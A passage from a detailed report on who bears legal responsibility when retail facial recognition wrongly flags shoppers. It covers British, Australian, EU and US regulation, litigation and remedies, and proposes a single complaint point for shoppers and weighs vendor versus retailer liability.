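There is a reasonable case for this leniency, since Facewatch had cooperated and a company that changes its practices may protect shoppers better than one that spends three years appealing against a fine. But because the ICO made no public order, outsiders can't check whether Facewatch kept its promises. The disputed case of the 39p paracetamol, for example, is hard to reconcile with a focus on repeat or significant offenders.

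After the ICO's decision, Facewatch announced that the regulator had found it "fully compliant with UK Data Protection law", and Big Brother Watch found it using the ICO's logo on a banner at a trade event. On 16 May 2023 the ICO wrote to Facewatch that such statements were misleading, because the ICO had examined only certain aspects of the service at one point in time, and asked the company to stop. Facewatch apologised within minutes and had removed the material by the next day. The ICO then added a paragraph to its public account saying that the decision was not a blanket approval of Facewatch or of live facial recognition.

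Facewatch's compliance page now accurately quotes the ICO on the company's "legitimate purpose" and the decision to take no action, but a shop manager who reads the quotations will not learn that the ICO had first found breaches.

### What the ICO will not disclose

The request that the ICO refused in August 2023 covered whether Facewatch's retailers are joint controllers. It also covered the ICO's assessment of whether facial recognition was necessary when shops could use guards and ordinary CCTV, and whether it served a "substantial public interest", as the law requires.

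The ICO (2023) withheld its views on those questions too. It wanted to protect its legal advice, and it argued that publishing the information could damage other investigations and make companies less willing to cooperate. It also said it held no further guidance or policy on what generally makes a public interest "substantial".

Two years later, somebody asked the ICO for guidance and internal position papers on facial recognition in shops. The ICO withheld that information too, according to *IC-401014-G2Y5* (2025).

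The ICO could publish its conclusion without the legal advice behind it, which is normally kept private. Whether shops share legal responsibility for scanning every customer is a basic question for the thousands that now use Facewatch.

### Advice to shops and newer complaints

On 3 July 2026 the ICO published advice on retail crime, mainly for small shops. Its announcement, *How data protection law can help protect businesses from crime* (2026), assures owners that the law lets them protect themselves but says that facial recognition has to meet a "high bar".

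The ICO's advice, *Using personal information to protect your business from crime*, requires a retailer to show that facial recognition is necessary and that it has considered alternatives. The retailer must reduce the risks, including misidentification, and record all this in a data protection impact assessment. It also needs legal grounds for using biometric data and criminal allegations, a short policy document on how it handles them, and clear signs.

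The retailer must also consider case by case whether someone belongs on a watchlist. A shop can do this for the people it enrols itself, but not for most people on a shared list, because Facewatch shows each subscriber only the incidents that subscriber uploaded. Unless the vendor makes that judgment for the shop, nobody makes it properly. The ICO does not mention vendors in the advice, even though most small shops could use the technology only by buying it from one.

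Parliament relaxed one of the rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which created a "recognised legitimate interest" in preventing crime. A business can rely on this ground without weighing its interest against the rights of the person concerned. The ICO suggests using it to share suspects' details with colleagues, but for facial recognition it says only that the retailer must find an appropriate ground. If the new ground does cover face matching, the balancing failure of 2022 might no longer break that rule, but Facewatch would still have to show that its scanning was necessary and meet the separate conditions for biometric data.

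Human review also matters legally, because the law sets stricter conditions for decisions that a machine makes alone. The ICO says that a person's part must be active and have a meaningful influence on the result. Facewatch tells the public that the rights concerning automated decisions do not apply to its service, because people are meaningfully involved. That claim becomes hard to defend if a guard throws out everyone the system flags without comparing the pictures.

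The ICO promised to revisit Facewatch if new incidents emerged, and several have. Byron Long's complaint names both Facewatch and B&M, as Nation.Cymru reported, but the ICO appears not to have published a decision on it. The complaint would be a good test of how the ICO divides responsibility between retailer and vendor, because B&M supplied a false allegation and Facewatch stored it and acted on it.

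The ICO has also received a complaint about Asda, which tried live facial recognition in five stores in Greater Manchester. Big Brother Watch made the complaint in May 2025, according to *The Data Brief*, a newsletter from barristers at 5 Essex Chambers. *The Data Brief* observed that private companies had not yet faced the kind of legal scrutiny that police forces had.

The ICO has been tougher on employers. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure and several associated trusts to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record when more than 2,000 employees came to work. It announced no action against the firm that supplied the equipment.

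The ICO has also pursued one vendor, Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the internet. It fined the company about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine, but in October 2025 a higher tribunal accepted three of the ICO's four grounds of appeal. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) explains that British law covers Clearview's activities because they relate to monitoring people in Britain, even though the company served foreign police and government agencies.

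Clearview is still fighting the fine. It argues that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The ruling should help the ICO against a foreign vendor that builds its own database of faces, but it would not help against a developer that only licenses software.

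### Bunnings and Kmart in Australia

Australia's Privacy Act applies to organisations that collect or hold personal information, and Australian law does not divide them into controllers and processors. A vendor that collects facial data can therefore have its own duties, although the Act has long exempted most businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less. Regulators have nevertheless concentrated on the retailers.

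Bunnings, a chain of hardware stores, used a facial recognition system from Hitachi in 63 stores between November 2018 and November 2021. Cameras captured the face of everyone who came in, and the software compared it with a list of people whom Bunnings considered a risk because of past crime or violence. If a face did not match, the software deleted it within a few milliseconds.

In November 2024 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, found that Bunnings had broken the Privacy Act by collecting sensitive information without consent, not properly telling customers about it, leaving the collection out of its privacy policy and not setting up adequate procedures to comply with the Act. Kind accepted that facial recognition might have been efficient and cheap, but thought it intruded too much on the many customers who had done nothing wrong. She did not fine the company, but ordered it not to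 repeat the practice and to destroy, after a year, any of the data it still held.

Bunnings asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to reconsider, and on 4 February 2026 the tribunal overturned the most important finding. It agreed that even a momentary capture counts as collecting someone's information, but held that Bunnings did not need consent. The tribunal found that the company could reasonably use facial recognition for the limited purpose of fighting serious retail crime and protecting staff and customers from violence.

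The tribunal upheld the findings about notice, the privacy policy and procedures. Bunnings should have carried out a formal, written assessment of the privacy risks before switching the system on. A retailer in its position has to record how serious the threat is, what else it has tried, what the system does to ordinary customers and how it will limit the harm. The supplier can provide facts for that assessment, particularly about accuracy, but it can't decide for the retailer whether the violence in a particular store justifies scanning everyone who enters.

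The investigation concerned only Bunnings, so neither Kind nor the tribunal made a finding against Hitachi. False matches were also not the deciding issue. The case therefore does not rule out holding suppliers responsible for accuracy.

Kind's office published guidance for retailers on the day it announced the original finding, and revised the guidance after the tribunal's decision. In the 2024 version, the office expected businesses to assess privacy risks first, show that less intrusive measures would not work, inform customers, deal with inaccuracy and bias, and keep reviewing the system. The tribunal's ruling makes the necessity test easier to meet for a shop with a serious violence problem, but every shop still needs to do the written assessment.

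Kmart had a weaker justification than Bunnings. Between June 2020 and July 2022, it scanned everyone who entered 28 of its stores, mainly to catch people who claimed refunds dishonestly. In September 2025 Kind announced that this too was unlawful, because the system did little to prevent fraud and intruded on thousands of people whom nobody suspected. The tribunal's later ruling on Bunnings relied heavily on the danger to staff, which refund fraud doesn't usually involve. Kind's finding was again against the retailer only.

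An earlier Australian case suggests that a retailer can't avoid responsibility by having a supplier run its facial recognition. In 2021 the regulator found that the convenience chain 7-Eleven had broken the law with feedback tablets that photographed customers, even though a supplier ran the face matching. Later that year it also found against Clearview AI, which had collected Australians' pictures itself, so the regulator can also hold a vendor responsible when the vendor does the collecting.

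### Providers and deployers under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats facial recognition rather like a product with safety rules. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. A vendor can be a provider even if it never receives images of shoppers' faces, so it can have duties towards shoppers' safety that it would not have under the GDPR.

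A shop system that identifies people on a watchlist as they enter counts as "remote biometric identification" under the EU AI Act, because it works at a distance and without their active involvement. The Act classes such systems as high-risk where other laws allow their use. Its ban on live facial recognition in public places applies only to law enforcement, including work that others do on behalf of the police. A shop that looks for its own suspects is outside that ban, but one that scans customers for the police might not be.

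Article 16 lists the provider's main duties. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must manage its risks, check the quality of its training and test data, write technical documentation and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. It must tell deployers how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. It must also have the system formally assessed, register it, monitor it after sale and correct it if it doesn't comply. Rite Aid's vendors could leave most of these duties undone while disclaiming responsibility for the results.

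The provider must also design the system so that nobody acts on an identification until at least two trained and competent people have separately confirmed it. According to the Act's introduction, the two can work for different organisations, so an analyst at the vendor and a guard in the shop could satisfy the rule, but only if both actually compare the faces.

Under Article 26, the retailer, as deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, and monitor it. If the retailer controls the input pictures, it must make sure they are suitable. If it has reason to think the system poses a serious enough risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell people that it is using such a system to help make decisions about them. It must generally keep any automatic logs it controls for at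 least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise. That is far longer than Facewatch says it keeps alert records in Britain.

This division matches what each party controls fairly closely. The provider is responsible for the software and its documented accuracy, and the deployer is responsible for the store entrance, the staff and its own enrolment pictures. A vendor that runs a shared watchlist would probably be both, because it supplies the system and also uses it. If the vendor licenses its matching software from another company, which a British retailer may never have heard of, Article 25 requires a written agreement under which that company supplies the information and technical access the vendor needs.

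### When a retailer becomes the provider

Article 25 also sets out three ways in which a retailer can take on the provider's duties:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The rebranding rule could easily apply to a supermarket that puts its own logo on the software and promotes it to shoppers as "our" security system. The supermarket and the vendor can agree in their contract to divide the work differently, so this is one of the few places where contract terms affect the roles.

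A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or purpose. Moving the threshold within a range the provider tested should not count, but retraining the software on the shop's own pictures might.

Suppose a shop buys software that confirms employees' identities at the stockroom door by comparing each employee with one stored picture. The Act does not treat this use as high-risk. If the shop then uses the software to search for suspected thieves among its customers, this change of purpose makes it the provider of a high-risk system, and the shop must do the testing itself. This is fair, because the original vendor had no reason to test its product on a crowd. The vendor must still cooperate, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

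Few of these duties apply yet. The rules for this kind of high-risk system were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the law that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives vendors some reason to sell systems before the deadline and change them little afterward, even though older facial recognition software makes more mistakes.

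### Data protection law can still forbid the system

A facial recognition system that complies with the AI Act may still be illegal to use in a shop. The Act does not authorise the processing of biometric data, which the GDPR prohibits unless an exception applies. Customers who are only there to shop have not given valid consent, so a shop usually has to rely on the exception for substantial public interest, which requires a basis in EU or national law.

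Britain's Data Protection Act includes such a basis, for preventing or detecting unlawful acts. Spain had no equivalent that covered a supermarket. In 2021 its regulator fined the chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for using live facial recognition in its stores, finding that the chain had no lawful basis and that the scanning was neither necessary nor proportionate. Big Brother Watch cites these findings when it argues that the ICO has been too lenient. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ICO, because the two regulators applied different national laws. Still, Spain's decision applied to the retailer, which had chosen to use the system, and a better algorithm would not have changed the result.

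### Which regulators can reach the vendor

| Law | Reach over the vendor | Reach over the retailer | Action over facial recognition in shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| British data protection law | Full duties if it runs a watchlist; narrower ones if it is a processor; none if it only licenses software | Its entries and its staff's response, and perhaps the scanning jointly with the vendor | The ICO found breaches by Facewatch but took no enforcement action |
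| Australian Privacy Act | Duties if it collects or holds faces and no exemption applies | Collection, notice, and written assessment of the risks | Findings against Bunnings, partly overturned, and Kmart; none against Hitachi |
| EU data protection law | Much the same as in Britain | Much the same as in Britain, but often with no legal basis for the scanning | Spain fined Mercadona about €2.5 million |
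| EU AI Act | Testing, documentation and monitoring, even if it never handles a shopper's face | Proper use, oversight, monitoring and logs | None yet; the duties start on 2 December 2027 |

Outside these three places, regulators have also started with the retailer, as the US Federal Trade Commission did with Rite Aid and New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner did with Foodstuffs. They do this partly because the retailer is easy to identify and can't deny that it decided to use the system. To prove a fault in the software, a regulator needs test results and engineers.

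Once its rules apply, the AI Act will be the only one of these laws that requires a software supplier to test its product for accuracy before a shop uses it, even if the supplier never handles the data or makes any claims. How much this helps will depend on national authorities, which will have to hire people who can judge a face matching test. Fines for most breaches of these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms.

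European courts may also give vendors more responsibility under the existing GDPR. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the banks relied on it heavily. A shopper could make a similar argument about a vendor whose alerts guards nearly always obey. A careful human check at either firm would be a good defence, and British courts do not have to follow the ruling. But a vendor that calls its alerts recommendations would have to show that shops sometimes reject them.

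## Who compensates a wrongly identified shopper and clears their name

A regulator's fine goes to the state. A wrongly identified shopper may still want an explanation, compensation, and the correction of any record that lists them as a thief. Different firms may be responsible for each. Only Sainsbury's could explain to Warren Rajah why its staff had approached the wrong man, and Facewatch had nothing to correct because he was not on its watchlist. Byron Long needed both firms to act, because B&M had made the false accusation and Facewatch was storing it.

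### What shoppers met when they complained

According to SmarterArticles, Rajah had to send Facewatch, a facial recognition company, his passport and a photograph of his face to establish that he was not on the list. The software had never misidentified him. Facewatch then told him it had played no part in the approach, so he had to take the matter up with the supermarket.

The identity check is justified because without it, an abusive former partner or a curious employer could find out whether somebody was on the list. Facewatch promises in its *Privacy Notice* to delete the proof of identity as soon as the company has verified it. But it may keep other data from the request for up to six years, so its record of an innocent person's enquiry can outlast a suspected thief's entry, which it normally keeps for only one year after the last incident.

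Ian Clayton rang the number on the Facewatch poster after staff in Chester told him to leave. A recording told him that the company did not take calls and to send an email. He had to make a formal request for his data instead. Facewatch's undated notice does give a telephone number for its data protection officer, so either the policy has changed or the notice is out of date.

The retailers have usually offered vouchers as compensation. Sainsbury's offered Rajah £75. B&M, which had accused Long of stealing £75 worth of goods, offered him £25, which he refused. A voucher is of little use to someone who is now afraid to go back to the shop. Accepting one as a gesture of goodwill does not normally end a legal claim, but accepting it "in full and final settlement" usually does.

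In late October 2026 several shoppers went to the House of Commons and described their experiences to the Labour MP Allison Gardner. SmarterArticles says that they "gave evidence", but Tech Times UK describes a meeting sponsored by Big Brother Watch. The meeting was apparently not a committee inquiry, so the companies did not have to attend or produce records. The shoppers complained that the signs in stores, which carry QR codes, told them too little once a dispute had started. Asking a guard may not help either, as a TechRadar reporter found that security staff at a Sainsbury's in south London knew little about how the system worked.

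One couple who went to Home Bargains for vitamins apparently had no chance to dispute the accusation before management ordered them out. The husband said he was afraid to go into a shop afterwards. An apology would have helped him more if it had come with proof that no other store would stop him.

### What each firm must explain and correct

British law lets people ask any organisation for the data it holds about them. The organisation normally has a month to reply, or three if the request is complex. Facewatch keeps alerts for seven days, so it may delete the relevant one before replying. Routine deletion is not a crime, unlike destroying data to avoid disclosing it. Facewatch says it can keep data for longer if it expects legal proceedings. A shopper should therefore write to both Facewatch and the retailer within days, mention a possible claim, and ask them to preserve the alert and the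 CCTV.

A request to the vendor is most useful after a wrong enrolment, because the vendor holds both the picture and the allegation. After a false match, the vendor may hold little about the shopper except the alert, and it can't simply hand over the details of the person who is on the list. After a wrong approach, the vendor may have nothing, and the shopper will need the shop's footage.

The law on corrections is stronger than these experiences suggest. Under the UK GDPR, a person can demand that each firm controlling their data correct inaccuracies. They can also require the firm to restrict its use of a disputed entry while checking it, with exceptions such as protecting other people's rights. After correcting or erasing an entry, the firm must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. New Zealand's rule 7 is similar.

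Facewatch could comply easily if it still knew which shops had received the entry. But its notice gives inconsistent periods for keeping alert records, the longest of which is a week. If those are the only records, the company may no longer know which shops to tell when a complaint arrives two weeks later. It could solve this by keeping a list of the shops, without any faces, for as long as the entry exists.

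Since June 2026, controllers in Britain have also had to provide a way to complain about data protection, such as an online form, and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. This would have helped Clayton, who complained a few months before the rule took effect. A shopper still has to complain to the retailer and the vendor separately, because neither has to deal with the other's part.

### False imprisonment, defamation and negligence

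Throwing an innocent person out of a shop is generally lawful in England. Shoppers enter with the owner's permission, which the owner can withdraw without a good reason, provided the decision is not discriminatory. A shopper whom staff treated worse because of race could claim for injured feelings under the Equality Act, mainly against the retailer. Otherwise, a shopper has to show that staff behaved unlawfully or that what the firms said or recorded was unlawful.

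False imprisonment requires a complete restriction of someone's movement, even a brief one, so telling a shopper to leave does not qualify. A guard who keeps a shopper in a back office has imprisoned them, and the guard's employer is normally liable unless the law justified the detention.

Whether a guard has a defence for detaining a wrongly identified shopper can depend on the kind of error. A member of the public who arrests someone on reasonable suspicion of a past theft has a defence only if somebody committed that theft. After a false match, another person probably did commit a theft, so the guard may have a defence if the alert gave reasonable grounds for suspicion. If the shopper was wrongly enrolled, there may have been no theft. If nobody stole the £75 of goods in Cardiff, a guard who had detained Long would have had no such defence, however convincing the alert.

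A vendor is rarely liable for wrongful detention because it detains nobody. A firm that only gives information to the police is not usually liable either. In *Davidson v Chief Constable of North Wales*, reported in 1994, the Court of Appeal held that a store detective was not liable for an innocent customer's arrest because the officers had used their own judgment. Facewatch could make the same argument if one of its planned police alerts led officers to the wrong person.

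The retailer and the vendor can both be liable for defamation. A guard who calls someone a thief in front of other customers may commit slander, and a vendor that sends shops a written alert falsely accusing someone may commit libel. According to Tech Times UK, some shoppers told TechRadar that they had seen their faces flagged on overhead screens. Such a display could communicate the accusation to everyone at the tills.

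However, the claimant must prove that the statement caused or was likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. The harm is probably small if only strangers who will never see the shopper again heard it, though it might be serious if a neighbour was in the queue. The claimant normally has only a year to sue.

The firms could also rely on qualified privilege. This defence protects honest statements between people who have a duty or legitimate interest in making and receiving them, unless the claimant proves malice. Warning nearby shops about a thief could well qualify, but the defence may not cover sharing the warning more widely. Slough council put a resident, Jane Clift, on a register of violent people and circulated the entry widely. In 2010 the Court of Appeal upheld her £12,000 libel award because privilege did not cover recipients who had no need to know. The court relied on the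 council's human rights duties as a public body, which a private company does not have. A shopper could still argue by analogy that a shop 40 miles away had no need to know about a suspected petty theft.

Negligence is probably the shopper's weakest claim against a careless vendor. English courts do not normally award damages for negligence that causes only distress, unless the distress amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness. The vendor may also not owe the shopper a duty of care. In 2013 the Court of Appeal rejected a negligence claim against the credit reference agency Equifax, whose records had wrongly shown a man as bankrupt. The court declined to add a duty of care to the protection he already had under data protection law. A judge might well treat a shared list of suspects the same way.

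### Data protection damages

Most British shoppers have a better chance of compensation under data protection law, because it covers distress without a diagnosis and can allow claims against a vendor that runs a watchlist. Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the rules, and the Data Protection Act 2018 confirms that damage includes distress.

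In August 2025, the Court of Appeal held in *Farley v Paymaster* that the damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. The case concerned police officers' pension statements, which a company had posted to old addresses. A claimant still has to prove harm, and an unfounded fear of what might happen is not enough. A shopper whom staff publicly ejected because of a false record should have little trouble proving distress.

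Proving the breach may be harder, because an inaccurate entry does not automatically break the law. Equifax also won on this point, since it had taken reasonable steps to keep its records accurate. But in 2020 the High Court found that Orbis, a London intelligence company, had not done enough to verify an allegation that two businessmen had delivered illicit cash. It awarded them £18,000 each. The ruling is a useful precedent for a shopper who can show that a vendor accepted a theft allegation without looking at the footage.

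Few shoppers should expect that much. In 2022 the High Court awarded a local politician £250 after prosecutors wrongly disclosed information about his case. A shopper publicly ejected over an accusation of petty theft seems to deserve more than £250, but the businessmen faced a far more serious allegation, in a dossier published around the world.

Article 82 also makes each controller liable to the shopper for the whole sum if several took part in the same data processing and each bears some responsibility for the damage. The one that pays can then reclaim the others' shares. Suppose a court awarded Long £3,000 and considered B&M two-thirds responsible. He could collect the full £3,000 from Facewatch, which could then recover £2,000 from B&M. If B&M had gone bankrupt, Facewatch would bear that loss instead of him. An indemnity between the firms could change how they divided the compensation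 between them without affecting what he received.

A controller can avoid liability by proving that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. This puts the burden of proof on the firm that has the records, which is fair. In the Manchester case, Home Bargains would struggle to prove this if its staff had not compared the pictures. Facewatch would have a much better chance in Rajah's case, where its alert was apparently correct. Rajah might also face an argument that a manager who merely looks at the wrong customer has not processed that customer's data.

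A processor is liable only if it breaches its own duties or acts outside the controller's lawful instructions. A developer that licenses software and never handles the data has no liability under Article 82.

### Product liability for software

European product liability law applies to the developer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The injured person does not have to be the buyer or prove carelessness, but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage.

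Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. One false match would not necessarily make face matching software defective, because no such software is perfect. Software that misidentified older women far more often than the developer had reported might be defective. A false theft allegation on a watchlist is harder to treat as a defect, because the directive excludes mere information and the entry looks more like information than a software fault. An analyst's wrong decision might also fall outside the directive, as a failure in a service.

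The vendor can be liable as the manufacturer, and the algorithm developer can be liable as the maker of a defective component. If either is outside the EU, the claimant can usually sue the importer or another representative. A retailer that only uses the system is not liable in this way, but one that sells or supplies it under its own brand can be. A vendor can't contract out of this liability, so a disclaimer like the one Rite Aid accepted would not defeat an injured shopper's claim.

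The directive also lets a claimant with a plausible case ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, judges can presume it if the claimant shows that it is likely.

But most wrongly identified shoppers will not have suffered damage that the directive covers. It covers death, physical injury, damage to property, loss of private data, and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to its introduction, the psychological harm must affect a person's general state of health and be of a kind that could require treatment, and privacy infringements and discrimination do not create liability by themselves. A shopper who develops post-traumatic stress disorder could claim, but humiliation,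 fear of going shopping and a sleepless night do not count without a medical diagnosis. Shoppers with only those harms would need to use data protection law.

Britain is not adopting the directive. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to "goods", which may or may not include software that a customer uses online. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, has begun reviewing the Act.

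| Claim | Against the retailer | Against the vendor or developer | Main difficulty for the shopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| False imprisonment | Yes, if its staff detain someone without legal justification | Rarely | Most shops eject people instead of detaining them |
| Defamation | For what staff say and upload | For the vendor's false alerts | Serious harm and qualified privilege |
| Negligence | Possible | Uncertain | Distress alone is not enough |
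| Data protection | For its own entries and use of data | Fully for a vendor that runs a watchlist, not for a developer that never handles data | Proving the breach; small awards |
| EU product liability | Only if it becomes the manufacturer, for instance by rebranding | Yes, for both | Ordinary distress does not count |

### Harvey Murphy's case in Texas

*Litigation Roundup* (Casady, 2024) reported that Harvey Eugene Murphy Jr. sued the department store chain Macy's and EssilorLuxottica, which owns Sunglass Hut, in Houston on 18 January 2024 over the use of facial recognition. Two men had robbed a Sunglass Hut there at gunpoint in January 2022. Murphy alleges that the companies wrongly identified him as one of the robbers, and that after his arrest three men raped him in the county jail while he waited for the authorities to clear him.

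Murphy's lawyers say he was in jail in Sacramento, California, on unrelated charges at the time of the robbery, according to NCJA's *False Facial Recognition Match at Macy's Led to Jail Assault*. That alibi should have been easy to check before the arrest. Prosecutors dropped the charge after confirming that he had been about 2,000 miles away, and he left jail within hours of the assault. He is seeking $10 million from the two companies and three individuals. The reported defendants do not include the firm that supplied the software.

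According to the lawsuit, EssilorLuxottica's head of loss prevention told police that the company, working with Macy's, had identified Murphy through facial recognition. In FOX 26 Houston's *Man suing Macy's, Sunglass Hut for $10 million following false arrest*, Murphy's lawyer, Daniel Dutko, said documents showed that Sunglass Hut took its video to Macy's. He said Macy's matched the robber's features to someone who had supposedly robbed Macy's before, then supplied Murphy's name.

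Part of this account seems to be inference. In remarks reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Dutko also called facial recognition "the only possible explanation", which would be an odd phrase if the documents stated it outright. Macy's declined to comment on the case, though it had previously said it used the technology in a small number of stores with a lot of organised theft.

Even if the software named the wrong man, other people's decisions contributed to his arrest. A Sunglass Hut employee picked him out of a police photo line-up. His lawyers believe the company's loss prevention team may have influenced the employee at a meeting beforehand, according to Androvett's *Man Sues Sunglass Hut, Macy’s over False Imprisonment, Sexual Assault*, a press release for the legal team. If that is right, the line-up was not an independent check on the match. A software vendor would still argue that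 the assault also depended on what the retailers, the witness, the police and the jail did after the match.

The courts have so far mostly dealt with where to hear the case. *Man Claims Facial Recognition AI Resulted In False Arrest, Actual Assault* (Mealey's, 2024) reported in March that the head of a retailer's loss prevention unit had moved it to federal court. Whether it stayed there depended on Murphy's allegation that a Texas resident had given police false reports. In July a magistrate judge called the question a "close call" but found the allegation sufficient and recommended returning the case to state court (*Magistrate Judge Recommends Sending AI Facial Recognition Suit Back To State Court*, Law360, 2024). The case returned to the Texas state court on 14 August (*Judge Agrees To Send AI Misidentification Case Back To State Court*, Mealey's, 2024). No trial, verdict or settlement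 appears to have been made public since.

### Whether any vendor has paid

There appears to be no public record of a facial recognition vendor paying damages to a wrongly identified shopper. "Sara", the young woman from Manchester, has the strongest known British claim because Facewatch conceded the false match, but no judgment or payment seems to have been made public. The firms may have settled privately with her or others.

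Vendors have paid in American cases about collecting biometric data without consent. Illinois law lets people claim at least $1,000 for a violation without proving further harm, and it covers suppliers as well as the businesses that use their equipment. Kronos, which supplied time clocks that scanned employees' hands or fingers, agreed to pay $15.3 million in 2022. The workers did not have to show that a clock had misidentified them.

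Recent suits of this kind have gone less well. National Law Review's *Home Depot Facial Scan Lawsuit Voluntarily Dismissed* (2025) reports that a customer who sued the hardware chain over face scanning at self-service checkouts dropped the case in October 2025. Neither side explained why, and he can sue again. Clearview AI agreed to give people a stake in the company's future value to settle claims that it had misused their public photographs. It offered a stake partly because it could not afford a large cash payment. A federal appeals court has since thrown out the deal, whose benefits it considered "meager", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

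### Why most shoppers recover little

A British shopper with a claim worth £1,000 could easily spend more than that on a solicitor. Courts usually handle straightforward claims of up to £10,000 on the small claims track, where the winner can't normally recover lawyers' fees. The shopper can bring the case alone, but will then be arguing about similarity scores and joint controllers against a company with its own lawyers.

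Wrongly accused shoppers could share the cost of a claim by suing together, but the Supreme Court made this difficult in 2021. In *Lloyd v Google*, it rejected a claim on behalf of some four million iPhone users because each would have had to prove individual damage. Shoppers' cases differ even more, since staff may have spoken quietly to one person at the door and searched another's bag.

A shopper also has to choose whom to sue before seeing the records that would show who was at fault. Suing both the vendor and the retailer is safer, but it risks a second set of legal costs if one of them turns out to be blameless. An early court order to disclose the alert and the footage would help, though applying for one also costs money.

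Settlements can be good for individual shoppers, who get paid sooner and avoid a public trial about whether they are thieves. They are less useful to everyone else, because a confidential settlement sets no precedent and may hide a faulty photo or match threshold from the next person it harms.

Finally, the defendant may be unable to pay. A shopper who won damages from Rite Aid over its conduct before bankruptcy would have had to claim alongside its other unsecured creditors. A small vendor could fail after one serious lawsuit. In Britain a claimant can sometimes recover directly from an insolvent firm's insurer, but only if the policy covers that kind of claim. Retailers could reduce this risk by buying only from vendors with suitable insurance.

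### One place to complain

A single contact point would remove much of the work that these shoppers had to do. Staff should give everyone they approach a card with the contact point's address and the alert's reference number. Either the retailer or the vendor would have to accept the complaint, pass it to the other within a day, and make sure the shopper got one answer covering both the match and the accusation. The reference number would let the firms find the record without a passport, though they would still need proof of identity before disclosing any pictures.

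The United States already has a similar rule for credit records. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an agency that receives a dispute generally has five working days to notify the business that supplied the information and 30 days to investigate. It must correct or delete anything it finds to be inaccurate or cannot verify. If the same rule applied to watchlists, a shop would have to support its accusation or have the entry deleted, and Long would not have had to rely on the CCTV footage surviving.

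Once the firms found an error, the contact point would have to make sure the correction reached everyone who had received the entry, and send the shopper written confirmation. It could also offer a modest fixed payment, which the firms would divide between themselves later. The shopper should remain free to refuse it and sue.

Some real thieves would dispute their entries to get them suspended, as retailers will point out. The contact point could dismiss complaints that merely repeat a settled one, and an entry about violence could stay active during the check, with a note that the person disputes it. For an alleged theft of a few pounds, finding out whether the accusation is true is worth a fortnight without alerts.

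Even if a vendor can't judge what happened in someone else's shop, it can ask the shop for the footage and delete the entry if the shop sends none. Retailers would end up apologising for the vendor's mistakes, but they can recover the cost under their contract with the vendor, whereas a shopper has no such contract.

Both firms may also fear that an apology will count against them in court. English law largely addresses this through the Compensation Act 2006, under which an apology or an offer of redress is not by itself an admission of negligence or breach of statutory duty.

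The cost should be manageable. If one in 1,000 of Facewatch's alerts in 2025 had led to a complaint, the contact point would have received about ten a week, which a few people could handle. A much higher number would mean that the company had wrongly accused more shoppers than its accuracy figures suggest, or that many complaints were dishonest, and it would need to find out which.

The best objection to sending a correction is that it could further invade the shopper's privacy. Telling 50 shops that a woman is innocent could mean sending them her picture again, including some where nobody remembered the first alert. The correction should therefore include only the alert's number, date and time, with an instruction to disregard it. A shop would need to see her face again only if its staff had already confronted her or kept their own copy of the picture.

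## The arguments for holding the vendor, the retailer or both responsible

Many wrongly accused shoppers receive no compensation, and that outcome is a legal choice too. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972), a classic article on the economics of law, points out that when a loss stays with the victim, the state has in effect given whoever caused it a right not to pay. That right is hard to defend here, because a shopper can do almost nothing to avoid a false match except shop elsewhere. The serious disagreement is over whether the retailer, the vendor or both should pay instead.

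People who hold the vendor responsible and people who hold the retailer responsible both appeal to control or to cost. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident they could not have avoided by acting differently. On this view, the firm that could have prevented the mistake should answer for it.

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi put more weight on cost. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, ranks Calabresi's 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents* as the most important in its field for fifty years. The book is the main source of the idea of the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning whoever can prevent a harm for the least money. The aim is to minimise the combined cost of harm and prevention, so a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents is a waste.

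The firm with more control may not be the one that can prevent mistakes at the lowest cost. A vendor that has followed every industry standard may not be to blame for a mistake, but it may still be able to prevent the next one for a few pounds per shop.

### The case for the retailer

The strongest reason to hold the retailer responsible is that an employee has to act on an alert before it gets anyone thrown out, and the retailer can tell its employees to do nothing until they are sure. This was central to the US case against Rite Aid.

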